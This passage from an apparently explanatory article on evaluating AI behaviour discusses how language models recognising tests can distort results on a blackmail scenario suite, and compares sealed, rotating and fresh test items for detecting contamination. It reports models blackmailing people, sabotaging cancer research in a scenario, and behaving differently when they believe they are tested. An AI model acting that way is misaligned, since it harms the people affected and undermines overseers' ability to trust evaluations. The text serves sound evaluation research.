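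New phrasings of the blackmail scenario, or new scenarios of the same type, would probably not have revealed the problem, because the training covered the whole type. Developers who train on data like this need to test the behaviour in quite different situations, such as ordinary advice or long tasks without an obvious temptation.

Published accounts of misbehaviour could affect training too. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learn some expectations about AI behaviour from science fiction. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written about blackmail. If stories can improve behaviour, published transcripts of models blackmailing people could plausibly make it worse, but this experiment doesn't show by how much. For their experiments, the researchers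 chose models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

### When a model recognises a test

A familiar suite can also give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic gave this reason for not publishing Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on the blackmail suite, in a passage of the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In all three of the suite's basic scenarios, the model often said it thought it was in a test. The suite consisted of many similar variants of those scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

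Suppose a model recognises 80% of test items as tests, and behaves well on 99% of those but only 90% of the rest. Its pass rate on the suite is 97.2%. If it never mistakes a real request for a test, users will get good behaviour only 90% of the time. Adding more items of the same kind would make the 97.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 90%.

A model may recognise a test and do well on it without the recognition causing the good result. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the suite, which could have both improved its behaviour and made it more familiar with such scenarios, so it might have behaved just as well if it had not recognised the test.

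Recognising an artificial scenario might make a model behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models read the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems do in fiction. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the suite would overstate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

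Developers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by giving it the same request with and without signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used a similar method to study refusals. A difference would show that the signs matter, but finding no difference is harder to interpret because the model may recognise both versions as tests.

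### What fresh items protect and what they cost

Developers can keep a suite informative in several ways, which protect against different problems:

| Method | What it preserves | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed held-out set, used at every release | A fair check, as long as developers learn little from each result | Developers can't read the failures |
| Items used once | The ordinary statistical guarantees | A full set of new items for every release |
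| Rotating sets | A fair check, and failures that developers can read afterwards | A steady supply of new sets |
| Fresh phrasings | A check of whether the model knows only the old wording | Misses training on similar situations |
| Requests from real use | A close match to what users ask | Privacy, harder grading and few serious failures |

Using each item only once requires the most items of any method. In the running example, 50 new items for every behaviour at each of the first ten releases would total 31,250. The developers could instead reserve single-use items for the most serious behaviours.

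Rotating test sets gets more use out of each one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that organisers of a series of benchmark competitions keep several test sets and turn the old one into a validation set after each round. For a behavioural suite, the developers would use a sealed set to check one release, then open it, read the failures and add the items to the suite. After that, its scores would no longer be an independent check. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned models directly on Recht and colleagues' 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, the models scored about 0.4 points higher on those images than models tuned on other data.

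Developers can replace items and still compare releases fairly, as long as they keep some anchor items or can still run the old versions.

People who mean to help can also compromise a sealed set. If someone reads a failure and describes it to the team that writes training data, the item has influenced the model even though its text never left the set. To limit what the team can learn, the person who runs the sealed items could report only whether each behaviour met its standard. If a behaviour fails, the team can search for new examples of the problem without opening the set.

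Requests from real use are the best defence against a model that recognises tests, because they don't look like tests. But they come with no rule for what counts as a pass, and a random sample contains few serious failures. A company that also trains on its users' conversations has to exclude the sampled requests from training.

### Explaining a gap between old and fresh items

Suppose the new version passes 92% of the old items and 80% of the fresh ones. The fresh items may be harder, the old ones may have reached the training data, or the developers may have tuned the model to them. Running other sets and other models can help to tell which:

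| Cause of the gap | Sealed items written with the old ones | Outside model trained before the old items existed | Outside model trained after their publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh items are harder | Score like the old items | Shows a gap | Shows a gap |
| Published items reached training | Score lower than the old items | Shows no gap | May show a gap |
| Developers reused the old items | Score lower than the old items | Shows no gap | Shows no gap |

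Sealed items provide the clearest comparison, and they work like Kaggle's split between public and private test data. When the developers write 100 items for a behaviour, they pick 50 at random and seal them. The two halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so a clear gap between the model's scores on them means that the model or its developers have learned something about the open half. If the developers didn't seal any items at the start, they have to rely on outside models for comparison.

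The last column separates contamination from reuse, because another company's model may have trained on the published items, but its developers have not tuned it to this suite's scores. This works only for leaks through public data. If the company running the suite has training data of its own that resembles the suite, as Anthropic does, the resulting contamination will look like reuse. To tell the two apart, the company would have to search that data for similar situations or train a model without it.

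Comparisons with outside models can be misleading if those models are much weaker than the new version. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10, the older method lost 12.5 points and the best model only 2.9, so the size of the drop depended on the model's ability. Developers should choose outside models with similar scores, or fit a line to many models as Recht and colleagues did. On their line, a model that scores 95% on the old CIFAR-10 images would score about 88% on the new ones, so a score of 80% would be a reason to suspect contamination or reuse.

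A single behaviour usually has too few items to distinguish a gap between old and fresh items from chance. With 50 independent items in each set, the standard error of the 12-point gap is about seven points, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 2,000 old and 2,000 fresh items across all 40 behaviours, the standard error falls to about two points, even after allowing for phrasing families with a ρ of 0.6. The developers can therefore look for a gap across the whole suite first, then write more fresh items for the behaviours where it seems largest.
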